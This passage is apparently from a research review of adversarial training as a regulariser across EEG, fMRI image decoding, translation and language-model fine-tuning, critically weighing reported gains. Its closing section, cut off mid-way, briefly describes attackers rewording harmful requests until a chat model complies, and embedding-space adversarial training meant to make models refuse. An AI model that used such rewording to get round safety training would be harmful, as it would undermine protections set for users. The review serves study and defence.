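In *A3E*, Chen, Jia and Wu (2024) earlier studied users who do supply some labelled trials. Their method aligns these trials, adds a copy of each with the amplitude scaled up or down by 5%, trains on PGD examples, and combines several networks trained from different random seeds. The calibration set was the first 20% to 60% of the new user's trials. They aligned the test trials with the covariance of the calibration set, so the alignment used no information from the test data.

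In one experiment, a network was trained on pooled recordings from other people, then fine-tuned for a new user without access to those recordings. The accuracies below are averages over three motor imagery datasets.

| Fine-tuning method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.26% | 29.48% |
| ABAT | 66.66% | 46.98% |
| ABAT with scaled copies | 69.79% | 52.07% |
| ABAT with scaled copies and an ensemble | 71.45% | 55.25% |

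All the methods used alignment, so the difference between the first two rows comes from the attacks. This difference is 0.4 points on clean trials, compared with 3.1 for the scaled copies and 1.7 for the ensemble. The published comparison does not test scaled copies or an ensemble without attacks, so a developer interested only in clean accuracy cannot tell from it whether the attacks are worth including. The scaled copies also double the number of trials, so some of their benefit may come from more training.

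When the training data also included other people's recordings, with noise added to hide their identities, the scaled copies no longer helped. Clean accuracy was 71.44% without the copies and 71.04% with them. This fits the usual pattern, in which data augmentation helps most when training data are scarce.

The A3E and SAFE experiments both include BCI Competition IV 2a, the dataset on which ABAT gained 3.5 points from its attacks. The table compares clean accuracy on that dataset after training with and without attacks. All results use EEGNet and the same alignment.

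| Training and test setting | Ordinary training | With attacks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, later trials (original ABAT test) | 69.8% | 73.3% | +3.5 |
| Fine-tuned for a new user after pooled training | 62.78% | 61.51% | −1.3 |
| Fine-tuned for a new user after federated training | 61.68% | 59.67% | −2.0 |
| New user's trials plus others' disguised recordings | 68.37% | 69.59% | +1.2 |
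| New user's trials plus others' original recordings | 67.60% | 69.19% | +1.6 |
| New user without calibration, pooled training | 50.84% | 51.15% | +0.3 |

The original result is the largest and the only one obtained by choosing the best of several perturbation sizes. All the others used 0.03 standard deviations. Fine-tuning on the new user's attacked trials alone reduced accuracy, while training on those trials together with other people's clean recordings increased it. However, six comparisons on the same nine people are too few to establish this pattern. The combined training resembles the mixed objective of Goodfellow and colleagues.

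### Designs that sought accuracy first

Other groups have used adversarial perturbations mainly to make up for the shortage of EEG data. Ali, Saif-ur-Rehman and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the decoding accuracy of EEG signals by the introduction of anchored-STFT*, turned each recording into images that show how the strength of each frequency changes over time. They trained a network on these images and used its gradient g to create extra training examples:

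x_new = x + ε · g/‖g‖

This method fixes the perturbation's overall length at ε and changes each entry in proportion to how sensitive the loss is to it, while FGSM changes every entry by the same amount. Ali and colleagues argue that the method therefore concentrates on meaningful features. However, the gradient reflects the features that the trained network relies on, and some of those may be chance patterns in its training set. The examples also come from a network trained beforehand, so they do not adapt to the weak points of the network that later learns from them.

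Adding these examples gave slightly higher average accuracy than adding FGSM examples. An attack of limited length also did slightly better than FGSM on fully labelled MNIST. The complete system reached 81.8% accuracy, compared with 78.3% for EEGNet, on BCI Competition IV 2b, in which nine people imagined left-hand or right-hand movements. But the system also used a new kind of frequency analysis and a new network. The frequency analysis alone raised accuracy by 3.7 points over the standard version, so the perturbations probably contributed little to the lead over EEGNet.

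Ali and colleagues also found that how a dataset is split affects accuracy more than most changes to the decoder. Their system scored 81.8% when they trained it on the first three sessions and tested it on the last two, but 89.5% when they mixed all the sessions and split the trials at random. A random split lets the decoder train on trials from the same sessions it is tested on, which removes much of the mismatch between sessions that it would face in use.

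Virtual adversarial training, which perturbs inputs to change the model's own prediction, has also produced a small gain. In *Transformer-Based Network with Optimization for Cross-Subject Motor Imagery Identification*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used it in a network that combines EEGNet with attention layers, which relate distant parts of a recording. They trained on eight people from BCI Competition IV 2a and tested on the ninth. Average accuracy was 63.56% with virtual adversarial training and 62.01% without it. One person gained 4.77 points. The average gain of 1.55 points is significant at the 5% level only if the nine people's gains have a standard deviation below about 2 points.

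Removing the attention layers had a far larger effect, a drop of 19.43 points. Tan and colleagues also scored about 10 points higher than SAFE on the same nine people. The figures are not directly comparable because the preprocessing differed, but the gap suggests that the choice of network and preprocessing can matter more than the choice of attack.

Ni, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Cross-State and Cross-Subject Visual ERP-Based BCI With Temporal Modeling*, combined adversarial training with a model of how the signal changes over time. They wanted decoders of brain responses to visual stimuli to lose less accuracy on a new person or a person in a different mental state.

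### Accuracy that rises under attack

Chowdhury and Hossain (2026), in *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure*, report far higher figures for a small network with three convolutional layers. It correctly classified 88.21% of clean trials and 73.02% after an FGSM attack. In other results, apparently for a hardened version, accuracy was 100.00% at ε = 0.1, 99.99% at ε = 0.3 and 99.94% at ε = 0.5.

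DeepConvNet, a larger network in the same comparison, scored 47.66% on clean trials and 99.44% under attack at ε = 0.1, although an attack should not make trials easier to classify. Label leaking from the FGSM perturbations could explain this result, or test trials could have entered the training data. The researchers combined ten networks, each trained on nine tenths of the data, so nine of the ten would have been trained on any given trial from those data.

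Chowdhury and Hossain acknowledge that their results look unusually strong and attribute them to the image representation, consistent training settings and averaging over networks. None of these explains why attacked trials would be easier to decode than clean ones. They also do not describe how they trained the hardened networks, and they list adversarial training as future work. Their results are therefore not good evidence that small networks are robust or that attacks improve accuracy.

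### Independent replication

Most of the evidence that attacks can improve both accuracy and robustness in EEG decoders comes from one research group. Dongrui Wu is an author of the ABAT, A3E and SAFE papers. Chen, Jia and Wu wrote the A3E and SAFE papers, as well as the dedicated comparison of defences on aligned recordings, *Data alignment based adversarial defense benchmark for EEG-based BCIs* (2025). They promised to release the A3E and SAFE code only after acceptance, which makes early replication harder.

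The evidence for alignment, which includes gains that Wu quotes from independent groups, is much broader than the evidence that attacks add a further benefit. Li and colleagues, who work elsewhere, tested adversarial defences before ABAT existed, so their study did not test it. The studies by Ali, Tan and their colleagues are independent evidence that adversarial perturbations can slightly raise clean accuracy, but they used different attacks and networks and did not repeat ABAT or SAFE.

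A useful replication would train the same decoder on aligned recordings with and without attacks, fix ε in advance and report the result for each person. It should also include random perturbations of the same size and give every decoder the same normalisation, since normalisation accounts for most of SAFE's gain in clean accuracy.

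## fMRI decoding with adversarially trained image features

The EEG studies applied attacks to the decoder's own inputs. Adversarial training can also help a decoder that is never attacked, by changing the image features it has to predict. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (Bok, Waseda et al., 2026) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to identify which picture a person was looking at. The share of pictures identified at the first attempt rose from 20% to 33% when the image features came from an adversarially trained network instead of an ordinary one.

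### From a scan to a picture

An fMRI scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity, in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Decoding a picture from the scan takes three steps:

1. An image network turns every picture into a list of 768 numbers, its features.
2. A linear decoder learns to predict those numbers from the voxels. Each predicted number is a weighted sum of voxel responses.
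3. For a new scan, the decoder predicts a set of features, and a program ranks the candidate pictures by how closely their own features match the prediction.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of scans for which the correct picture ranks first, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which it ranks in the first five.

Many brain decoders use features from CLIP, a pair of networks that learned from 400 million captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar features. CLIP can classify a picture without further training, which is called zero-shot classification, by comparing the picture's features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Bok and colleagues suspected that some of CLIP's features depend on details that the brain hardly registers, so no decoder could recover them from a scan. They kept the decoder's design and training the same and changed only the image network, from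 CLIP to two adversarially fine-tuned versions, TeCoA and FARE.

### Two ways to make CLIP robust

*Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022) introduced TeCoA, which fine-tunes the image network on attacked, labelled ImageNet pictures. Minimizing the loss aligns an attacked picture's features with the text features of its correct class rather than those of the other 999 classes.

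Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, saw two problems with this. Training on a fixed list of classes can distort the features of everything outside the list. The loss also depends only on the direction of the feature vector, so its length can drift, which harms other systems that use the features. Their alternative, FARE, uses no labels. If φ is the network being trained and φ₀ the original CLIP network, FARE minimises the average of

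max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

The attack looks for the nearby picture z whose features are furthest from CLIP's features for the clean picture x, and training then reduces that distance. Virtual adversarial training is similar, but its target is a fixed prediction instead of fixed features.

Schlarmann and colleagues trained both versions for two epochs on ImageNet, with ten PGD steps per update. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that TeCoA originally used two steps and ε = 1, and that the new settings work better. The number in a name such as FARE-4 is ε in pixel levels. Under attacks with ε = 4, average zero-shot accuracy on 13 datasets other than ImageNet was 0.0% for CLIP, 32.4% for FARE-4 and 31.9% for TeCoA-4. FARE-4 and TeCoA-4 were both less accurate than CLIP on clean images.

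### Results on two datasets

The Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD) contains scans of eight people looking at everyday photographs. Bok and colleagues tested their decoders on 982 pictures that all eight had seen, so random guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time. The Generic Object Decoding dataset (GOD) is smaller, with five people and 1,250 pictures from ImageNet. Its 50 test pictures show categories absent from the decoder's training data, and the researchers averaged 35 scans for each picture, which removes much of the noise.

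They trained most decoders with a contrastive loss, which rewards a prediction for being closer to the right picture's features than to those of the other pictures in the batch. If pᵢ is the prediction from scan i and fᵢ the features of its picture, the loss for that scan is

−log( exp(pᵢ·fᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(pᵢ·fⱼ/τ) )

with τ = 0.03 and 128 pictures in a batch. A second term does the same from picture to scan. All the settings came from an earlier decoder built for CLIP, which if anything favours CLIP.

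The table shows contrastive results. The second column gives clean zero-shot accuracy on the 13 datasets, as measured by Schlarmann and colleagues. The third gives the similarity between features and NSD scans, measured by representational similarity analysis (RSA), which uses no decoder. RSA measures how different each pair of pictures is in the scans and in the features, then correlates the two sets of differences.

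| Image network | Zero-shot accuracy | RSA | NSD top-1 | GOD top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.1% | 0.285 | 20% | 29% |
| FARE-2 | 67.0% | 0.350 | 30% | 34% |
| FARE-4 | 61.1% | 0.366 | 33% | 37% |
| TeCoA-2 | 60.0% | 0.386 | 27% | 42% |
| TeCoA-4 | 54.2% | 0.425 | 30% | 52% |

All four robust networks beat CLIP on both datasets. Bok and colleagues describe FARE-4's gain on NSD as 13% relative to CLIP, but their figures show a gain of 13 percentage points, or about 64% in relative terms. The gain ranged from 8 to 16 points across the eight people, which is much more consistent than SAFE's gains on EEG. However, all eight results use the same fine-tuned network, so they don't show how much a second fine-tuning run would differ.

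The best robust network depended on the test. FARE-4 led on NSD retrieval, while TeCoA-4 led on GOD retrieval and had the highest RSA score. TeCoA-4 also led on both datasets when the researchers replaced the contrastive loss with ridge regression, a standard linear fit that penalises large weights. Ridge regression was much less accurate overall, with top-1 accuracy on NSD of 4% using CLIP and 7% to 10% using the robust networks.

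The one clear exception to the pattern was FARE-4 with ridge regression on GOD, where top-1 accuracy was 6%, compared with 8% for CLIP. With 50 test pictures, this is a difference of one picture per person. The two networks tied on top-5 accuracy, and FARE-4 had higher top-10 accuracy, at 54% compared with 44%.

The researchers also used the GOD decoders to identify the picture's category, rather than retrieve the picture, by comparing the predicted features with text features. TeCoA and FARE again beat CLIP, and TeCoA beat FARE.

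Results on GOD may make the robust networks look better than they are, because GOD's pictures come from ImageNet, which both fine-tuning methods used. The Hugging Face page for the public FARE-2 network confirms that it was fine-tuned on ImageNet. Although the test categories are new to the decoder, the image network may have already trained on them. TeCoA also trained on ImageNet's labels, which raised its ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 80.2% at ε = 2. This could explain why TeCoA did so well on GOD but fell behind FARE on NSD, whose pictures come from another collection.

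### Robust and non-robust features

The idea that CLIP's features include patterns the brain ignores goes back to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019). *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* argued that ordinary images contain patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by tiny changes to the image. People don't notice these patterns, but training a network only for accuracy doesn't discourage it from using them.

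They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

and robustly useful if this remains true under the worst allowed perturbation:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. An example is the score of the earlier linear classifier with 100 inputs. Its variance is 1, so E[y · f(x)] is at most 1, and an attack with ε = 0.1 reduces it by 1.0. The score is therefore non-robust however well it predicts the label. For a feature that uses just one of those inputs, the attack reduces E[y · f(x)] by only 0.1, so the feature is robust if its correlation with the label exceeds 0.1.

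To find out whether non-robust features really carry information about the label, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else did:

1. Take a training image, for example a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Attack an ordinary network so that it classifies the image as a cat. The image still looks like a dog.
3. Label the attacked image "cat" and add it to the new training set.
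4. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

Every label in this training set looks wrong to a person. When Ilyas and colleagues chose the new classes at random, the network still classified 63.3% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data and 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes, accuracy was 87.9%, compared with 96.6% after training on the original data.

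When the target classes are random, the attack might add a faint visible trace of a cat that the network could learn from. In a stricter version, all dogs were perturbed and relabeled as cats, all cats as another class, and so on. A network that relied on what people can see in these images would have called every real dog a cat. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet classes, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats.

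In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered unrelated images until an adversarially trained network gave them the same features as the original training images. Ordinary training on the altered images produced a network with good clean accuracy and a fair amount of robustness, even though the training included no attacks. When they used an ordinary network to make the images, the network trained on them had almost no robustness. This supports the view that adversarial training filters out non-robust features, which would also explain why it usually lowers clean accuracy.

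Later work has narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that non-robust features are less useful than natural ones, because a network can't learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for both kinds of attack.

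A third objection, which matters more for brain decoding, is that adversarial training may discard some details that the brain represents. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of objects that people can see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, stronger training would not necessarily make a network more like the brain.

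### Why low-variance directions matter

Ilyas and colleagues also worked out the effect of adversarial training in a simple case. Two classes have normally distributed inputs with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The best classifier uses the weights Σ⁻¹μ, so it puts large weights on directions in which the data vary little. Adversarial training with a limit on the perturbation's length leaves the estimate of μ unchanged but replaces each variance s with

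s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where λ falls as ε grows.

Suppose one direction has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. Each mean is one standard deviation from zero, so the two directions are equally informative. Ordinary training gives them weights of 1 and 10, so a change of 0.1 in the second direction shifts the score as much as a change of 1 in the first. With λ = 10, adversarial training gives them weights of 0.84 and 0.73, which makes the classifier less sensitive to the second direction but also means it makes less use of it.

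In this model, for a fixed total variance, the ordinary classifier is least vulnerable when the variance is the same in all directions. Euclidean alignment gives EEG recordings roughly this property, which fits the earlier suggestion that ABAT benefits partly from a better-shaped attack. The correspondence is only approximate, because Σ describes variation within a class, while alignment equalises power across channels.

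### Robust features on new image tasks

If adversarial training removes brittle features, the features that remain might be more useful for other tasks. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tested this on 12 image datasets in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* They trained networks on ImageNet with and without attacks, froze them, and trained a linear classifier on their features for each new dataset.

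The robust networks had higher average accuracy on all 12 datasets, although they were less accurate on ImageNet. The largest gains were on CIFAR-10, from 81.29% to 95.50%, and CIFAR-100, from 60.08% to 81.16%. The median gain was only 2.7 points, and the gains on three datasets were below 0.25 points. When the researchers retrained the whole network for each new dataset, the average gain shrank to about 0.75 points, and the robust networks were slightly less accurate on two datasets. The researchers also tuned ε separately for each dataset, which gave the robust networks one more setting to adjust, although they used different random seeds for the tuning and the final comparison.

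Among networks trained at the same ε, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on CIFAR-10. But after full retraining, a robust network with 66.12% ImageNet accuracy reached 98.67% on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.47% for an ordinary network with 77.32% ImageNet accuracy. Utrera and colleagues reached similar conclusions in concurrent work.

The best ε varied widely between datasets: measured as the length of the whole perturbation, it was 3.0 for CIFAR-10, 1.0 for CIFAR-100, and about a tenth of those values for most others. Salman and colleagues suspected that image resolution was the reason. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so they lack fine detail when enlarged to ImageNet size. When they shrank the images in all 12 datasets to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, the best ε for the other datasets moved towards the CIFAR values. Robust features therefore seem to help most when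 images contain only coarse information. fMRI scans may be similar, since each voxel averages over many neurons.

The robust versions of CLIP had zero-shot accuracy 6 to 19 points lower than the original, and LLaVA, a language model that takes in pictures through CLIP, also performed worse with them. These tests are harder than the transfer tests of Salman and colleagues because no new classifier was trained on the features. Still, the results make it unlikely that the fMRI gains came from features that are better for every purpose.

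### Simpler targets as a rival explanation

A robust feature changes little when the picture changes little, so it is smoother than an ordinary one. That smoothness alone may make it easier to predict from a scan. The decoder's output is a weighted sum of voxel responses. If tiny changes to a picture hardly affect any voxel, they hardly affect the sum either, unless the weights are very large. In that case, the decoder can't predict most of the variation in a feature that comes from such changes.

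For example, suppose a feature is the sum of two unrelated parts with equal variance. The decoder predicts the first part with a correlation of 0.6 and cannot predict the second. Its predictions then have a correlation of 0.6/√2, or about 0.42, with the whole feature. If fine-tuning removes the second part, the correlation rises to 0.6, although the decoder extracts no more information from the scan.

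Bok and colleagues would accept much of this, because they think the unpredictable part consists of non-robust features. It is still unclear whether removing it requires adversarial attacks. If fine-tuning with random noise, or keeping only the few directions in which CLIP's features vary most, worked as well, adversarial training would just be a compute-intensive way to simplify the target. In Miyato and colleagues' experiments on fully labelled images, random noise produced about half the gain that adversarial perturbations did.

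The RSA scores involve no decoder, so the robust networks' advantage can't come only from how well a linear fit works, as one version of this explanation holds. But removing noise from the features would raise RSA scores too. In the table, networks with lower zero-shot accuracy have higher RSA scores and GOD accuracy, without exception, which suggests that losing detail is part of what helps. NSD retrieval follows a different order, perhaps because finding one photograph among 982 takes detail that TeCoA-4 has lost. Five related networks are too few to confirm either interpretation.

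To see what the decoders relied on, the researchers covered small patches of each picture and measured how much less its features then matched the decoder's prediction. This produced maps of the regions that mattered most. For the top 1% of pixels, CLIP's maps and a robust network's maps overlapped by less than 0.1 on average, where 1 means identical regions and two random selections would overlap by about 0.005. For the top 20%, the overlap was 0.23 to 0.31, compared with 0.11 by chance. The robust network's maps were also more concentrated when viewed at a coarse scale.

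This shows that the networks use different parts of a picture, which both explanations predict, but it does not show that CLIP's regions are the wrong ones. Bok and colleagues found no clear statistical evidence that the CLIP decoder relied more on backgrounds, and they say people may use background information too. They also did not report how well the maps of two ordinary networks agree, so it is hard to tell how unusual the low overlap is.

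The study has no controls using ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, random noise, or smoothed CLIP features. The fine-tuning control would be especially informative for TeCoA, whose training groups pictures by class as well as making the features robust.

Models that predict brain responses from image features avoid part of the problem, because the measured responses are the same whichever image network is used, so no network has an easier target. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) used such models on NSD, including some built on ResNet-50s that differed only in their degree of adversarial training. The study found brain-like directions of sensitivity in the robust networks but not in the ordinary ones.

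Simpler features could still help in this direction by making the regression easier to fit. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023) offers a way to check this by splitting the error of a ridge regression into two parts. One depends on how a network's variance is spread across directions in its feature space, and the other on how well those directions match the brain data. Simplification would be the better explanation if robust networks' advantage came from the first part, while an advantage from the second would mean that their features are more like the brain's.

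## Language models and translation systems trained on perturbed text

The attacks used to train the robust versions of CLIP shifted each pixel by a few levels. Text can't be changed this slightly, because there is no word a hundredth of the way from "he" to "she". Replacing a whole word is a much larger change that readers notice, and it can alter the meaning so that the original label no longer applies.

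Language models turn each word, or fragment of a word, into a list of numbers called its embedding. An attack can either swap whole words or add a small perturbation to their embeddings. The perturbed embeddings usually match no real word, so an attacker who can only type cannot use them, but a training program can. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes embedding attacks as strictly stronger than text attacks because they can make changes that no text can. This is true only if the size limit ε is large enough for the perturbation to reach the embeddings of other words too.

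Training on adversarial attacks has usually raised accuracy on unperturbed text in both translation and language understanding. The results are less favourable for chat models trained to resist misuse.

### Word replacement in translation

A translation network has an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which produces the translation one word at a time. Each new word depends on the source sentence and the earlier words of the translation. During ordinary training the decoder receives the correct earlier words, but in use it receives the words it has produced itself, which may be wrong.

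Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, attacked both parts of the network:

1. Compute the gradient gᵢ of the translation loss with respect to the embedding of each source word xᵢ.
2. Choose a quarter of the source words at random. For each, a language model proposes the ten words most likely to appear in that position.
3. Replace xᵢ with the candidate x that maximises cos(e(x) − e(xᵢ), gᵢ), where e(x) is the embedding of x.
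4. Replace half of the words in the decoder's input in the same way, favouring those most closely linked to the altered source words. The correct translation remains the target.

The cosine in step 3 measures only the direction of the change, not its size. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0), and two candidates would move the embedding by (0.5, 0) and (2, 1). By the linear approximation behind FGSM, they would raise the loss by 0.5 and 2. Their cosines are 1 and 0.89, so the method picks the first, even though it would raise the loss less. Ignoring size probably helps keep the attack mild, as does the language model's bias toward plausible words.

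The training objective adds the loss on the altered sentences to the loss on clean ones, as in the mixed objective of Goodfellow and colleagues. It also includes the losses of two language models, one for each language, which share their embeddings with the translation network.

BLEU, the standard score for translation, measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with human references. On five Chinese–English test sets, the method raised BLEU by 1.8 to 2.8 points over an ordinary network, averaging 2.2. For English-to-German translation, it raised BLEU from 27.30 to 28.34 with a smaller network and from 28.40 to 30.01 with a larger one. These results come from single training runs, but gains on every test set are unlikely to be due to chance.

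Developers of translation systems often create extra training pairs by using a second network to translate target-language text into the source language. With 1.2 million such pairs added, training with the attacks still raised scores by an average of 1.7 points.

Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of noise by replacing some words in the Chinese validation sentences with similar ones. The table gives BLEU scores for three training methods. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow originally designed the embedding attack for text classification.

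| Words replaced | Ordinary training | Embedding attack | Word replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.59 | 45.11 | 46.95 |
| 5% | 41.54 | 42.11 | 44.20 |
| 10% | 38.84 | 39.39 | 41.71 |
| 15% | 35.71 | 36.44 | 39.89 |

Word replacement led by 2.4 points on clean text and 4.2 points at the highest noise level, so it made the network more tolerant of noise. But the noise resembled the changes used in training and was not an attack on the network, so the experiment provides little evidence about resistance to a determined attacker.

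### Which replacements improved the translations

The ablations on the same clean validation set separate the parts of the method.

| Added to the clean translation loss | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.59 |
| Language models | 45.08 |
| Language models and source replacements | 45.23 |
| Language models and decoder replacements | 46.26 |
| Both kinds of replacement, no language-model losses | 46.61 |
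| Everything | 46.95 |

Source replacements, the closest equivalent of an ordinary adversarial attack, added 0.15 points on their own and 0.69 when the decoder's input was also perturbed. Decoder replacements alone added 1.18. Much of the gain may therefore come from preparing the decoder for its own mistakes, and training with any plausible wrong words might do that.

Cheng and colleagues did not test this directly, which would have required choosing at random among the language model's candidates. Their nearest control is SwitchOut, which replaces words at random in both sentences. It raised BLEU by an average of 1.1 points on the five Chinese–English test sets, half the full method's gain. The other half can't all be attributed to the gradient, because SwitchOut also lacks the language-model losses and the language model's choice of plausible words.

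The share of replaced words acts much like ε. With no decoder replacements, changing a quarter of the source words raised BLEU slightly, but changing half lowered it to 44.25, below the score from ordinary training. At that rate, some of the altered sentences probably no longer matched their reference translations in meaning.

### Perturbed embeddings in fine-tuning

Most language models first learn from a very large body of general text. Developers then fine-tune them on a particular task, often with only a few thousand labelled examples, so overfitting is a risk. FreeLB attacks the embeddings during fine-tuning. It starts from the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues, with the embeddings X of a sentence as the input and a limit on the length of the whole perturbation δ.

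Ordinary PGD training computes several gradients to find δ and updates the weights only at the final point. But each backward pass that supplies the gradient for the attack can also supply the gradient for the weights, at almost no extra cost. FreeLB keeps these gradients and, after K steps, updates the weights with their average:

(1/K) Σ ∇L(θ, X + δₜ, y), for t = 0 to K − 1

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The first perturbation, δ₀, is random, and each later one adds another step of the attack. The network therefore learns from a range of perturbations, as if the batch were K times larger. An earlier shortcut updated the weights after every step, so each perturbation had been computed for a slightly outdated network.

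Zhu and colleagues tested FreeLB on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks. It raised the overall test score of BERT-base, a model with 110 million parameters, from 78.3 to 79.4. The larger RoBERTa's score rose from 88.5 to 88.8. One of the tasks, RTE, involves judging whether one sentence follows from another and has only 2,500 training examples. RoBERTa's median development accuracy on it rose from 85.6% to 88.1% over five runs, although individual runs varied by more than a point.

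Gains on development data did not always carry over to test data. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, adversarial training raised RoBERTa's development accuracy from 77.6% to 78.8%, but the model's test accuracy of 72.2% was only 0.1 points above the published figure for ordinary training.

Zhu and colleagues link the gains to robustness, because attacks on the embeddings raised the loss of FreeLB models least. Their measurements do not always fit this explanation. On CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical, attacks raised the loss of a PGD-trained model about 20 times as much as that of an ordinary model, yet the PGD model scored higher, 70.8 against 69.9. On MRPC, which tests whether two sentences are paraphrases, the FreeLB model was the most robust but scored lower than the ordinary model, 91.2 against 91.7.

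### SMART and its ablation

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, kept the ordinary loss on clean text and added a penalty for predictions that change under attack. With p as the prediction on the original embeddings and q as the prediction on perturbed ones, they minimised

L(θ) + λ · average of max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ( KL[p‖q] + KL[q‖p] )

This is virtual adversarial training with a symmetric measure of change. A second penalty, the proximal term, uses no attack and discourages each update from moving the model's predictions far from those of a running average of its earlier versions, so that fine-tuning overwrites less of what the model has already learned.

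The accuracies below are for BERT-base on development data.

| Training | RTE (2,500 examples) | QNLI (108,000) | MNLI (393,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.5% | 91.1% | 84.5% |
| Proximal term only | 70.8% | 91.3% | 84.8% |
| Adversarial term only | 71.2% | 91.6% | 85.4% |
| Both | 71.2% | 91.7% | 85.6% |

The gain was largest on RTE, the smallest task, which fits the idea that attacks work as a regulariser. But the proximal term produced nearly all of that gain without any attack. The adversarial term clearly contributed more on the two larger tasks, though its gains there were below one point.

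It is also odd that two such different penalties improved RTE results by almost the same amount. Something common to both versions, such as more careful tuning, may account for part of the improvement. The stated ε was only 0.00001, and near the original input the divergence shrinks with the square of the perturbation, so the adversarial term probably had little influence.

Related training data helped more than either penalty. Jiang and colleagues trained BERT on several tasks together, without attacks, and its accuracy on RTE reached 79.1%. Adding SMART raised this to 81.2%.

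### Random noise in place of an attack

Neither FreeLB nor SMART was compared with random perturbations of the same size in these GLUE experiments. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, later found that noise alone could greatly change how a language model answers. They fine-tuned models on instructions paired with good responses, and at each step replaced the embeddings X with

X + (α/√(Ld)) · u

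where L is the number of tokens (words or word fragments), d is the length of each embedding, and every entry of u is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Such an entry has a variance of 1/3, so u has a length of about √(Ld/3) and the added noise a length of about α/√3, however long the text is. The method needs no extra gradient computations.

AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 to compare a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of an older model. On this test, LLaMA-2-7B won 29.8% of comparisons when fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset without noise and 64.7% when fine-tuned with it. Across four datasets, the average win rate rose from 57.7% to 72.8%. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same, so the noise improved the style or completeness of answers more than the model's knowledge.

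Length explains some of the improvement. On Alpaca, noise increased the average response from 375 to 1,062 characters, and judges tend to prefer longer responses. Asking a LLaMA-1 model trained without noise for a long and comprehensive response raised its win rate from 32.4% to 48.0%, compared with 62.0% for the model trained with noise. Preventing the model trained without noise from stopping early made its responses as long as those of the noise-trained model but raised its win rate only to 38.6%.

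GPT-4 may also exaggerate the difference. When the researchers judged 140 pairs of responses without knowing which model wrote which, they preferred the noise-trained model in 74.6% of the pairs that were not draws. GPT-4's figure for the same pairs was 92.8%.

Jain and colleagues also compared FreeLB with random noise, which the GLUE studies did not do. They fine-tuned LLaMA-1-7B on another instruction dataset and used ChatGPT as the judge. The win rate was 62.3% with ordinary training, 63.5% with tuned FreeLB, and 67.5% with random noise. With 805 instructions, a win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so FreeLB's gain could be due to chance.

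In this test, the adversarial direction added no benefit over random noise and may have made the perturbation less useful. This was one test with one model, and the researchers chose the noise level by its score on the same instructions. Win rate is also a poor substitute for clean accuracy, because an open-ended instruction has many good responses. On fully labelled images, where each input has one correct answer, random noise produced only about half of the adversarial gain. An equivalent experiment on GLUE would show whether text classification follows the same pattern.

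Jain and colleagues attribute their gains to less overfitting. The model trained with noise had a higher loss on its training data but a slightly lower loss on a different instruction dataset, and it copied less of the exact wording of its training responses.

### Safety training for large language models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers reword those requests or add text to them until the model complies. In adversarial training, developers find such attacks and train the model to refuse them. The equivalent of clean accuracy is how well the model still handles ordinary requests, including harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

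Searching for damaging words is slow. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturbed embeddings instead, which took 20 forward and backward passes per example. An earlier method based on words, R2D2, took 2,570. In the form given by Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, the objective is to minimise

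−α · E[ log p(safe | X + δ) − log p(harmful | X + δ) ] − E[ log p(y | X) ]

The first average is over harmful requests, with δ chosen to make the harmful response as likely as possible. The second is over ordinary instructions, without an attack.

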